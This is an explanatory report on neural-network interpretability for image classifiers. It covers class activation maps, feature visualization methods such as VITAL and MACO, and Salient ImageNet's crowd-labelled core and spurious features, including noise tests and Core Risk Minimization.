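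The blue grosbeak and the grandala are two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a grosbeak, the ordinary maps for the two classes are almost identical, because the blue body raises both logits. Finer-CAM replaces each neuron's importance for the target class with

$$\alpha_j^{a} - \gamma\,\alpha_j^{b}$$

where $\alpha_j^{a}$ and $\alpha_j^{b}$ are the neuron's importance for the target class and for a similar class, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is the ordinary map, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is a map of the logit gap. The team mostly uses 0.6 and averages over the three most similar classes. For the grosbeak, the highlight moves from the body to the wings.

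The part of the bird that the map highlights depends on the class it is compared with. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow finch, the ordinary map covers the yellow neck and chest. The map shifts to the wing when the siskin is compared with the Patagonian sierra finch, to the head with the canary, and to the back with the bananaquit. So the neurons that matter for *Andean siskin* depend on what the network has to distinguish it from.

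The measured gains are modest. The team masked the 5% of pixels that each map marks most strongly and measured how much more the model's confidence fell for the target class than for its closest rival. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with the team's method. The measure favours the method because both compare the target with a rival. The share of the map that falls inside a box around the object is a more independent check. It rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on another bird dataset but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on cars.

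Zhang and colleagues also show a bird on a beach whose ordinary map covers some of the beach. The comparison removes most of the beach from the map, which they attribute to the similar classes having similar backgrounds. This doesn't show that the network ignores beaches, because the beach may still help to separate both birds from all the other classes. When two classes have different backgrounds, the comparison emphasizes the background. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the water neuron's weight in the duck example would rise from 1.5 to 2.1, while the feather neuron's would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

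### Large weights and important weights

Methods that shrink networks often delete the smallest weights, on the assumption that the largest ones matter most. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class dataset of small photographs. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, which in this report is a connection between two neurons.

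One study ranked all the weights in a network by absolute value, and again by how much the accuracy changed when each weight alone was set to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so a weight's size is related to its importance, but only weakly.

In another experiment, they permanently set a tenth of the weights to zero and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. When they removed the largest tenth from ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed near 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The networks recovered from the loss of any other tenth. By removing smaller groups of weights within the largest tenth, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

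Chen and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by about as much as noise does, so the overlap figures are most reliable for small networks. The results have no error estimates, and removing the largest tenth of the weights may lower accuracy partly because it removes so much of the network's capacity. The experiments also cover weights from the whole network and measure overall accuracy, so they don't test whether a large class weight marks a neuron that matters for that class. They still give another reason not to rank by weight alone. Some deletion methods the paper reviews already multiply each weight by the activation it receives.

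### Supporting and suppressing neurons

The red comb in the duck example has a negative weight, so it helps to identify ducks by lowering the duck score on other birds. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, find negative weights throughout a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, and the second layer feeds ten outputs. They use a heatmap of the output weights to pick out neurons that support or suppress particular digits.

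| Digit | Supporting neurons | Suppressing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

The team concludes that the network relies on a combination of neurons for each digit, not on any single one. The logit gap makes some of these combinations easier to read. Neurons 2 and 3 support the digit 6 and suppress 9, while neuron 1 does the reverse, so all three help separate two digits that look like each other upside down. If all of a neuron's weights shifted by the same amount, its weights for 6 and 9 might no longer have opposite signs, but the difference between them would stay the same. Neuron 6 supports both 0 and 1, and it helps separate them only to the extent that its weights for those two digits differ.

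Yerrapati and colleagues read only the weights, and did not multiply them by activations or switch the neurons off. Neuron 5 has a strongly negative weight on 1, but if it is inactive on images of a 1, the weight doesn't lower the score for 1 on those images and affects it only when the image shows something else.

The "neural codes" of the title record which neurons are on and which are off for each image. For each digit, the team collects the codes of its training images and describes them with polynomial equations. The logits also depend on how strongly each neuron fires, which the codes leave out. In the example, the duck on water and the hen beside water both turn on all four neurons, so they would have the same code.

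To find out what a hidden neuron responds to, the team averages all the training images that turn it on and subtracts the average of those that don't. The resulting picture shows which strokes make the neuron more or less likely to turn on. This works for MNIST because the digits are centred, similar in size and on a blank background, whereas an average of duck photographs would mostly be a blur.

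## Making pictures of what a neuron detects

To see what a neuron in a photograph classifier detects, researchers either search a dataset for the images that activate it most or synthesize an image that activates it strongly.

### Top-activating images

The search begins like measuring selectivity, but researchers keep only the highest-ranking images. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) kept the top 1,000 of 50,000 photographs for each hidden neuron. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) kept 50 image patches.

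If the images are whole photographs, it helps to mark the region that activated the neuron. The simplest way is to enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph and overlay it. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the map for a standard-size image has only 7 by 7 positions, and each position depends on pixels far outside its own square. The bright area therefore shows roughly where the neuron is active, but the pixels that caused the activation may lie elsewhere.

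Using patches avoids part of this problem. Görgün and colleagues cut the photographs into patches before the search, rank the patches by the neuron's average activation, and keep at most one patch per photograph. If a patch of plain water activates a neuron as strongly as a duck on a pond does, the duck isn't needed for that level of activation.

Attribution methods instead trace the activation back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, divides a neuron's activation among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer. *VITAL* gives an example with a neuron that detects animal ears. On the same photograph, one channel in an earlier layer is active on the ears and another on the background, but LRP assigns relevance only to the ears. The background channel's activation map alone would not show that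 the ear neuron doesn't depend on that channel.

All of this depends on what the dataset contains. If it has no pictures of ducks on grass, the search can't show how the neuron responds to them.

### Activation maximization

A synthesized image doesn't have to resemble anything in the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(h_j(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ for the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The procedure is gradient ascent on the pixels:

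1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the objective would change if that value rose slightly.
3. Change all the values a little in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Repeat, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Training a network uses the same kind of gradient, but there the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed.

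Without the penalty, the result looks like noise, even though the neuron responds to it strongly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each one by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which can be large with so many terms. A fine pattern spread over the whole image can therefore raise the activation faster than drawing a bill or a wing. Another likely cause, described in *Feature Visualization*, is that many networks shrink their maps by skipping positions or pooling, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. According to the article, nobody fully understands these patterns, but they seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

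Regularizers are the constraints that push the search towards more natural images. *Feature Visualization* groups them into three families.

| Regularizer | How it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Also weakens real edges |
| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that fragile patterns stop paying off | Works best together with a frequency penalty |
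| Learned prior | Restricts the search to images that a generative model considers likely | Mixes what the neuron detects with what the generative model has learned |

The article's own pictures also rely on describing the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescaling them so that the fine ones no longer dominate the gradient. MACO, a 2023 method that several later papers use, goes further by fixing the strength of each wave at its typical value in photographs and letting the optimization change only the waves' positions (phases).

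Stronger regularization makes the pictures more realistic but can bring back the correlations that activation maximization was supposed to remove. For example, a generative model trained on photographs may well put a duck on a pond even if the neuron responds only to duck bills.

Another common flaw is that the picture repeats the same feature. Because a channel's activation is averaged over all positions, a picture full of bills scores higher than one with a single bill. Nguyen and colleagues describe ostrich pictures with several heads and no body. Each step strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new ones. To counter this, Nguyen and colleagues first produce a single blurry object, then update the centre of the picture more often than the edges.

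### Pictures of neurons and pictures of classes

The same procedure can maximize a class logit $z_k$ instead of a hidden neuron's activation. For the invented duck classifier from the previous section, it would tend to produce an image with bills, water and feathers, whose neurons have positive weights on *duck*, and without red combs. Water in that image would suggest that the duck score depends on water, without identifying the neuron responsible. A picture of what the water neuron detects wouldn't show that the neuron raises the duck score.

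Maximizing a single logit can also produce a picture that leaves out a feature the network uses. If a shift in the water neuron's weights made its duck weight negative, as in the previous section, maximizing the duck logit would remove water from the picture, even though the network still used water to tell ducks from hens. Maximizing the difference between the duck and hen logits would avoid this problem.

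Maximizing the class probability would also avoid it, but *Feature Visualization* reports that this produces worse pictures. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which doesn't require drawing the class itself.

### Why one neuron may need several pictures

Activation maximization usually produces one picture per neuron, which may show only one of the things the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a neuron whose single picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. It then generates several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of these have no eyes, which suggests that the neuron responds to the texture of fur. The neuron's top-activating photographs also support this, and they include a spoon with a similar texture. Another neuron's pictures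 show cats, foxes and cars.

The reward for being different can also add things that the neuron doesn't need, such as stray eyes. Nguyen and colleagues take the variety from real images instead. For a class logit, they record the 4,096 activations of a late hidden layer for each of the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs. They group the photographs into ten clusters with similar activations and average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. Activation maximization then starts from these averages instead of noise. For a hidden neuron, they cluster the 1,000 images or patches that activate it most.

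The bell pepper pictures include a single red pepper on a white background, several red ones, and green ones still on the plant. For *grocery store*, one picture shows rows of produce and another shows the shopfront. Some of the produce pictures raise the grocery store logit, but the network's top prediction for them is *custard apple* or *fig*.

For *fishing reel*, the clusters differ largely in their backgrounds. They include reels on white, dark, ocean blue and forest green backgrounds, reels next to fish on grass, and people fishing at sea. The average of 15 photographs taken at sea is already blue before the optimization starts, and the optimization may leave the blue unchanged if it doesn't affect the reel logit. The picture therefore shows that the logit can be high with a blue background, but not that the blue raises it or that the network recognizes reels partly by the sea.

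### VITAL

*VITAL* looks for a picture whose activations in the network are distributed like those of real reference images, rather than one that maximizes the neuron's activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of it, and for a hidden neuron they are the 50 patches described above.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, so their locations no longer matter. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted lists. If $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation in the synthetic picture and $\bar r_{(i)}$ is the average $i$-th lowest activation in the references, the loss for a channel with $n$ positions is

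$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_{(i)} - \bar r_{(i)}\big)^2$$

Gradient descent on the pixels then reduces this loss over all channels in several layers. Suppose a channel that detects bills has activations at four positions of 0.2, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, from lowest to highest, while the averages for real photographs are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5. The position with 3.0 gets a target of 2.5, but those with 2.9 and 2.8 get targets of only 0.5 and 0.1, so the optimization keeps one bill and removes the other two.

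The pictures are much easier to recognize than earlier ones. The table gives results for ResNet-50. DeepInversion, the closest competitor, maximizes the class score and uses statistics of the network's features.

| Method | ResNet-50 recognizes the class | CLIP recognizes the class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximization with rescaled waves | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
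| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The CLIP column is more informative because CLIP played no part in making the pictures. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, ResNet-50 still recognized 99.9% of the pictures, but CLIP's score fell to 47.3%. Evidently, the network used to make a picture can still recognize its class even when much of the picture's content is wrong.

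Neither score shows that the network uses what the picture contains. These class pictures come from the version of the method that uses the class only to choose reference photographs and does not use the weights on the class logit. If duck photographs contain ponds and the network represents water at all, the picture will tend to contain water, whether or not water raises the duck score.

For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues address this with relevance weighting, multiplying each activation by its LRP relevance for the target neuron before matching the distributions. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, but if it contributes nothing to a neuron that detects beaks, its relevance is near zero and little of it appears in the picture.

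They also tried the weighting on classes. The weighted picture of *agaric*, a mushroom, shows little besides the cap and its colour, while the unweighted one shows more of the mushroom. They acknowledge a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning, but it isn't clear which one the weighting favours. They seem to associate it with readability, but the example suggests that it makes the picture more faithful and less readable. The network appears to rely on the cap, so the weighted picture leaves out the stem, which people also look at.

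In either case, the network may use a background that is missing from the picture. The method averages over the references, so a background that matters in only a few of them becomes faint. If a water channel has a weighted activation of 2 in ten of the 50 photographs and 0 in the rest, its target is the average, 0.4. The relevance scores are also estimates, and for a class they concern only that class's logit rather than the gap between it and a rival's. Finally, the published pictures use a transparency map to hide the areas the optimization changed least.

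Other results in the same paper are a reason for caution. Görgün and colleagues used an existing method to find the top concepts for several classes, where a concept is a combination of neurons. The top five include grass for *rabbit* and *German shepherd*, and water for *bear*. Tests that change the background or switch neurons off can help show whether the network needs these concepts.

### Picturing the neurons behind one prediction

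A class picture is the same for every photograph, but Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, make a new picture for each prediction. They score each neuron's contribution to the predicted class with integrated gradients. This method raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps and computes how strongly the logit depends on each neuron at each step. A neuron's score is the average of these values times its activation. In the penultimate layer, this score is the product $w_{kj}h_j$ from the previous section, computed for a single image.

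The method picks the six neurons with the highest scores and uses MACO to make one picture that maximizes the sum of their activations. Yamauchi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes by running the resulting pictures through the same classifier. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the pictures to the class it had predicted for the original photograph, with 1.19 times its original confidence on average.

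For a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the figure was only 11%. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. Picturing six of those features instead of six neurons raised the figure to 99%.

The ResNet-50 result shows that a picture made from six neurons is usually enough to produce the prediction, but the network may not have needed those neurons for the original photograph, where hundreds of others also contribute. Because the score is the sum of the neurons' activations, a picture that activates two of them very strongly can score as well as one that activates all six. A viewer also can't tell which part of the picture activates which neuron.

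The method does not remove the background, so if a neuron for water is among the six, water can appear in the picture. In one example, the classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect. The method describes its pictures by choosing the best-fitting phrases from a list, and for *stick insect* it chose "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the network mistook twig-like bits of background for limbs. That is plausible, but language models wrote the list from prompts that included the class names, so it was likely to include antennae whatever the picture showed. The main scores for these descriptions measure how well they match the method's own pictures, which gives the method an advantage over those that describe the original photograph.

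### Why a selective neuron responds to other categories

A picture of the pattern that most activates a neuron doesn't always explain why the neuron responds to something unexpected, such as the spoon. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in macaques in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*. Some regions of the macaque brain respond more strongly to bodies than to objects, yet certain objects also activate them. The team recorded from small groups of neurons while the monkeys looked at 475 images of a computer-generated monkey and a selection from 6,857 images of objects.

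The method compares an unexpected image with one from the preferred category:

1. Run the monkey images through a trained ResNet-50 and learn weights $w_i$ that predict the recorded response from the network's features $a_i$.
2. Take an object that activates the recording site strongly, and find the monkey image whose features are most similar to it, counting each feature by its weight.
3. Trace the features of both images back to the pixels, giving feature $i$ an importance proportional to $a_i^{\text{object}}\,a_i^{\text{monkey}}\,w_i^2$.

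The product in the last step is large only if the feature is strong in both images and matters for the recorded response. The result is a pair of images with the shared parts highlighted.

Long, protruding parts of objects often matched arms or tails, and some compact objects matched a crouching monkey. The models' predictions also support the idea of shared features. The models had learned only from monkey images, but their predictions for objects correlated positively and significantly with the recordings at about 94% of the sites in one region and 95% in the other. Some objects shared no visible feature with the monkey images that most activated the same site. The team suggests that the site may respond to features missing from the monkey images, or that the model fails to capture them.

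The highlights explain the model's prediction, so they are only as reliable as the model. Lappe and colleagues show examples from sites where the model's predictions for objects correlated with the recordings at more than 0.4. They leave showing the monkeys the highlighted fragments to future work.

All the images had a plain grey background, so scenery can't explain the responses, but the study also didn't test how the method handles scenery. The team notes that the method also works for artificial networks. It could help show what a neuron in such a network responds to in the background. If a duck neuron also responds to photographs of lakeshores, pairing a lakeshore photograph with a duck photograph should highlight the water in both, provided that water is the shared feature.

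### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

A good picture should help a person predict what will activate the neuron, but many studies test something easier. Görgün and colleagues had 58 people rate how well pictures matched a class name or a set of reference images, and describe other pictures in their own words. VITAL did clearly better than the other methods. However, people could rate a picture as a perfect match for "duck" even if the neuron responds only to the pond.

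Their other study, with 42 people, comes closer. It follows an established test in which participants use the pictures to predict how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, affect a neuron's activity. For nine hidden neurons of ResNet-50, participants answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the older wave-based method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. The paper reports no result for people who saw only real photographs, so the study doesn't show whether synthetic pictures are better than top-activating images.

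Running a synthetic picture through the network is a partial test of whether it shows what a neuron detects. For 90 hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues compared each neuron's response to its synthetic pictures with its response to the 50 real images that activate it most. A picture from VITAL activated the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these images 56% of the time. The figure was 26% for MACO and 31% for the wave-based method, although both are designed to maximize activation. Their regularizers, and perhaps the limits of the search, seem to reduce activation more than one might expect.

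This automatic test has the opposite weakness to the ratings. Unregularized maximization produces noise that would pass the test easily, because the neuron responds strongly to it, but a person would learn nothing from it. A complete test would require people, or a program standing in for them, to predict from the picture how the neuron will respond to new images.

### Misleading pictures and Prototype Generation

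A picture that passes a check on one network may mislead on another. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the pictures became misleading while the networks' decisions stayed the same. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues did this without changing a network's architecture, and largely preserved its performance.

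Another of Geirhos's arguments, about how a network processes the pictures, matters more to most researchers because they examine networks that nobody has tampered with. To compare how a network processes two images, one can rank each image's activations in a layer and compute the correlation between the rankings. The correlation should be higher for two photographs of the same class than for photographs of different classes. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic pictures of a class produced activations quite unlike those of its photographs, so such pictures may be poor evidence of how the network processes photographs.

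Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that this is a flaw of particular methods. They maximize a class logit by changing the pixels directly, penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, and shift, rotate and rescale the picture much more than usual. To choose these settings, they tried 125 combinations on the *goldfish* class and kept the one whose pictures produced activations closest to those of real photographs. They then tested the method on 11 other classes, comparing each picture's activations with the average for 100 photographs.

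| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic picture | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For *Alaskan malamute*, the picture scored 0.53, while a picture made with the older method from *Feature Visualization* scored 0.22, well below the average for photographs of other classes. Geirhos's criticism therefore seems justified for the older method.

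The new pictures score higher than real photographs, but this doesn't make them more natural. Each photograph's pose and lighting pull its activations away from the average, so a picture without such details can have activations closer to the average. The measure is also coarse, since photographs of the right class and of other classes differ by only about 0.1 in score. It can't show whether the network uses the background, because a duck on a pond would produce natural activations either way.

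Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can't guarantee a correct account of a network without strong assumptions about that network. Tagade and Rumbelow answer that ordinary test sets have the same limitation, because two networks that agree on every test image may differ on other images. This is a fair point, but a test set at least consists of the kind of image that people want the network to handle. Tagade and Rumbelow don't address networks altered to produce misleading pictures. They also picture only class logits, so their results don't show that pictures of hidden neurons are reliable.

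Their most useful evidence comes from testing a prediction on real photographs. ResNet-18's synthetic picture of *academic gown* contains a prominent face, but its picture of *mortarboard*, the square cap worn at graduations, has only a faint one. They predicted that a face would make the network mistake a mortarboard for a gown. On photographs of mortarboards without faces, accuracy was 92.3% and the average probability of *academic gown* was 0.05. On mortarboard photographs with faces but no gowns, accuracy fell to 70.5% and the gown probability rose to 0.25. The photographs may also have differed in other ways, such as how much of the image the cap filled. Still, comparing the two synthetic pictures had suggested a spurious feature, and the network's errors on real photographs fit the prediction.

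## Asking people whether a feature is object or background

Even with top images and synthetic pictures, someone has to decide whether a neuron responds to the object or to its surroundings. Singla and Feizi had paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk decide. They used the answers to build Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks that mark core and spurious features.

The neurons came from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, in which an algorithm changes each image slightly to fool the network, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. Such "robust" networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their neurons are easier to visualize because optimizing a photograph to raise a neuron's activation changes it visibly, whereas with a standard network people often can't see the changes.

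### What the workers saw

For each class, Singla and Feizi took the five penultimate-layer neurons that contributed most, on average, to the class logit. The workers saw three displays for each neuron.

- The top images are the five photographs that activate the neuron most, out of those that the network assigns to the class.
- The neural activation map is the neuron's map from the last convolutional layer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the photograph. The workers saw it as a heatmap with the highest values in red.
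- The feature attack is activation maximization that starts from the photograph instead of noise. It runs for 25 steps, within a limit on the total change, and makes whatever activates the neuron more prominent.

Unlike a class activation map, a neural activation map covers only one neuron and leaves out the class weight, so for a given photograph it does not depend on the class.

A second panel described the class with its name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three photographs. The workers then said whether the red region was mainly on part of the main object, on a separate object or on the background. They also rated their confidence and had to give a reason. Five workers judged each neuron-class pair. The feature counted as spurious for that class if at least three of them chose the background or a separate object, and as core otherwise.

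An early trial defined a feature as spurious if removing it wouldn't change the object's label. Workers marked limbs as spurious for *dog*, because a dog is recognizable without them. In the final version, workers judge only whether the feature is part of the object, so a "core" feature isn't necessarily one the network needs to recognize the class.

### The label belongs to the pair

The study covered 232 classes, or 1,160 pairs, and the workers judged 160 pairs, from 93 classes, to be spurious. For *space bar*, *miniskirt* and *seatbelt*, all five neurons were spurious. Spurious features appeared at every rank of importance but were more common at ranks four and five, so studying more than five neurons per class would probably reveal more of them.

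The classes with a top neuron that responds to the background include *albatross*, *black swan*, *oystercatcher*, *geyser* and *sorrel* (a kind of horse). A later extension of the study added *loggerhead* (a sea turtle), *mountain tent*, *snowmobile* and *bee*. Some of these classes share a neuron. For example, neuron 1697 is spurious for both *albatross* and *great white shark*.

A neuron can be core for one class and spurious for another, as the flower neuron is for the daisy and the butterfly. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows another example, a neuron that probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for *Alpine ibex*, *marmot* and *ski*, and core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. A network needs something like a mountain detector to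 recognize volcanoes, and training can then give that neuron a positive weight on *ibex* as well.

### From heatmaps to masks

Singla and Feizi used the workers' judgements to label many more photographs. For each of a class's five neurons, they took the 65 photographs of that class that activate the neuron most. They used each photograph's heatmap as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, for the feature the workers had judged. This produced 52,521 photographs with core masks, spurious masks or both.

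This works only if the neuron responds to the same thing in all 65 photographs. In a further study, workers compared the five photographs with the highest activations with the five with the lowest, for each of the 160 spurious pairs. For 152 of the pairs, a majority said that the heatmaps marked the same thing.

Singla and colleagues later repeated the check on all the pairs, using 260 photographs per pair and a stricter procedure. About 96% of the core pairs passed, but only 87% of the spurious ones. The masks are therefore less reliable for backgrounds than for objects, which is a drawback because people mainly use the dataset to study backgrounds.

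### Adding noise to the object or the background

With the masks, one can damage a region and see whether a network still recognizes the photograph. Singla and Feizi added random noise:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is the noise and $m$ is the mask. $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the noise is strongest where the mask is close to 1. The noise strength $\sigma$ was usually 0.25, which is low enough that a person can still see what the photograph shows. Regions were not blacked out, because networks have not been trained on photographs with black patches.

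They ran this test on a standard ResNet-50, not on the robust network the neurons came from. The test can therefore show that the standard network is sensitive to a region, but not that the labelled neuron is responsible.

The standard network recognized about 95% of the *drake* (male duck) photographs. Adding noise to either of the two spurious regions, which include water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any of the three core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

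The effect of one neuron's region varies widely between classes. Neuron 925 probably responds to water, and workers judged it spurious for every class in this table.

| Class | Accuracy lost with noise on the region | Photographs lost, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 points | 27 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 points | 18 |
| Black swan | 4.6 points | 3 |
| American coot | 3.1 points | 2 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 points | 2 |

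A "spurious" label is therefore weak evidence of how much the network depends on the feature. The neuron ranks first in importance for both the hippopotamus and the merganser, so the importance ranking doesn't predict the loss either.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because it allows a comparison between the most damaging spurious region and the least damaging core region. Spurious masks also tend to let in more noise overall, probably because a background fills more of the picture than a head or wing.

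To correct for this, Singla and Feizi took 15 of these classes and, where needed, raised $\sigma$ until the total noise in the two regions was similar. They report similar trends, which their figures mostly support. Noise on the spurious region still did more damage in 11 of the 15 classes, including *drake*. But for *house finch*, noise lowered accuracy by 60 points on the core region and 25 on the spurious region. Noise on the core region also did more damage for *coucal* and *jacamar*, and for *bulbul* the two differed by a single photograph. However, the same amount of noise in a smaller area is stronger at each pixel, so the correction isn't neutral.

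Noise on spurious regions lowered the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core regions, averaged over classes. Singla and Feizi conclude that such networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of region. However, the two averages are hard to compare because they come from different photographs and partly from different classes.

### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues extended the labels to the remaining 768 ImageNet classes, where workers judged 468 of 3,840 pairs spurious. Adding the first study's results gives the total mentioned earlier, 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000.

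They also changed the noise test. The new version uses only photographs with at least one core mask, combines the core masks for each photograph and enlarges the combined mask to cover more of the object. Everything outside the enlarged mask counts as non-core. This avoids comparing different photographs, and the core and non-core regions now barely overlap.

A network that tolerates noise well will lose little accuracy wherever the noise is. The team therefore divides the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for their average:

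$$\text{relative core sensitivity} = \frac{c - s}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

Here $c$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $s$ is the accuracy with noise on it, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. For a standard ResNet-50, $c$ is 84.5% and $s$ is 57.6%, which gives a score of 0.46. Across 42 networks, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. The lowest scores came from CLIP transformers used "zero-shot", meaning they match images to text descriptions of the classes without training on ImageNet labels. Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38.

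The team then used the masks to train networks with Core Risk Minimization. Like ordinary training, this method minimizes the average error on the training photographs, but it adds noise outside the core region so that the network has to rely on the object. The best version added this noise to randomly chosen batches and also penalized the network when small changes outside the core region would affect its error.

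| Training of a ResNet-50 | No noise | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Core Risk Minimization | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The training uses the same kind of noise as the test, so the gain in the middle column is unsurprising. But greater tolerance of noise in general doesn't explain the result, because accuracy fell when the noise was on the core.

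### When the background helps

Removing every spurious feature from a classifier could do harm, because some of them are good evidence of the class. In one photograph, most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the network recognizes it by the flame. Others can cause errors, as in a photograph where what looks like a cloudy sky makes the network mistake a fireboat for an airship.

To see which is more common, Singla and colleagues looked at the robust network's activations without adding noise. For each of 324 classes that had both kinds of feature, they compared photographs that the network wrongly assigned to the class with those it correctly assigned.

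In 84 classes, the misclassified photographs activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less than the correctly classified ones did. The invented hen beside water, which the duck classifier labelled a duck, is an example. In 17 classes, the misclassified photographs activated the core neurons more and the spurious neurons less, so the spurious neurons helped to separate them from the correctly classified ones. In most of the other classes, the misclassified photographs activated both kinds of neuron more or both less, so the comparison does not favour either explanation.

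The team compared averages and did not switch any neurons off. Neurons outside the top five may also have caused some of the mistakes. The comparison does suggest that spurious features hurt more often than they help, at least in the classes where the two can be told apart.

Whether a background region raises or lowers a class's logit can depend on how much of the rest of the photograph is visible. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) used Salient ImageNet to study contextual distractors, which are regions that lower a class's logit when added to an otherwise complete image. They gradually revealed a mostly masked photograph and measured the distractor's average effect at each stage. The effect fell almost steadily, so a region can raise the logit when little of the object is visible and lower it when the whole object is visible.

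This matters for Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for a prediction among parts of an image. A region's Shapley value averages its effect over every combination of the other parts, including combinations that show hardly any of the object. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Shapley values and other methods often gave distractors more credit than the least core did. The least core is a rule from game theory that divides the total score so that no group of parts receives much less than the score it produces alone. The researchers chose regions that are harmful in the full image, so their study doesn't show how common such regions are.

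### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang and colleagues object to the noise test partly because noise makes photographs look unnatural. They also found that the results depend on how strong the noise is. Some networks, especially newer transformers, are trained on noisy images, so a comparison between different kinds of network may reflect their training more than their use of the background.

Their alternative is to sort the photographs that already exist. The spuriosity of photograph $x$ for class $k$ is the average standardized activation of the class's spurious neurons:

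$$\text{spuriosity}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{j \in S_k} \frac{h_j(x) - \mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of neurons that workers judged spurious for the class, and $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation over the photographs of the class. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps one very active neuron from dominating the ranking. Photographs of otters in water rank highest, and those of otters on land rank lowest.

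The spurious gap is accuracy on a class's ten highest-ranked validation photographs minus accuracy on its ten lowest-ranked. Wang and colleagues measured it for the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. All 89 networks they tested did worse on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 points on average.

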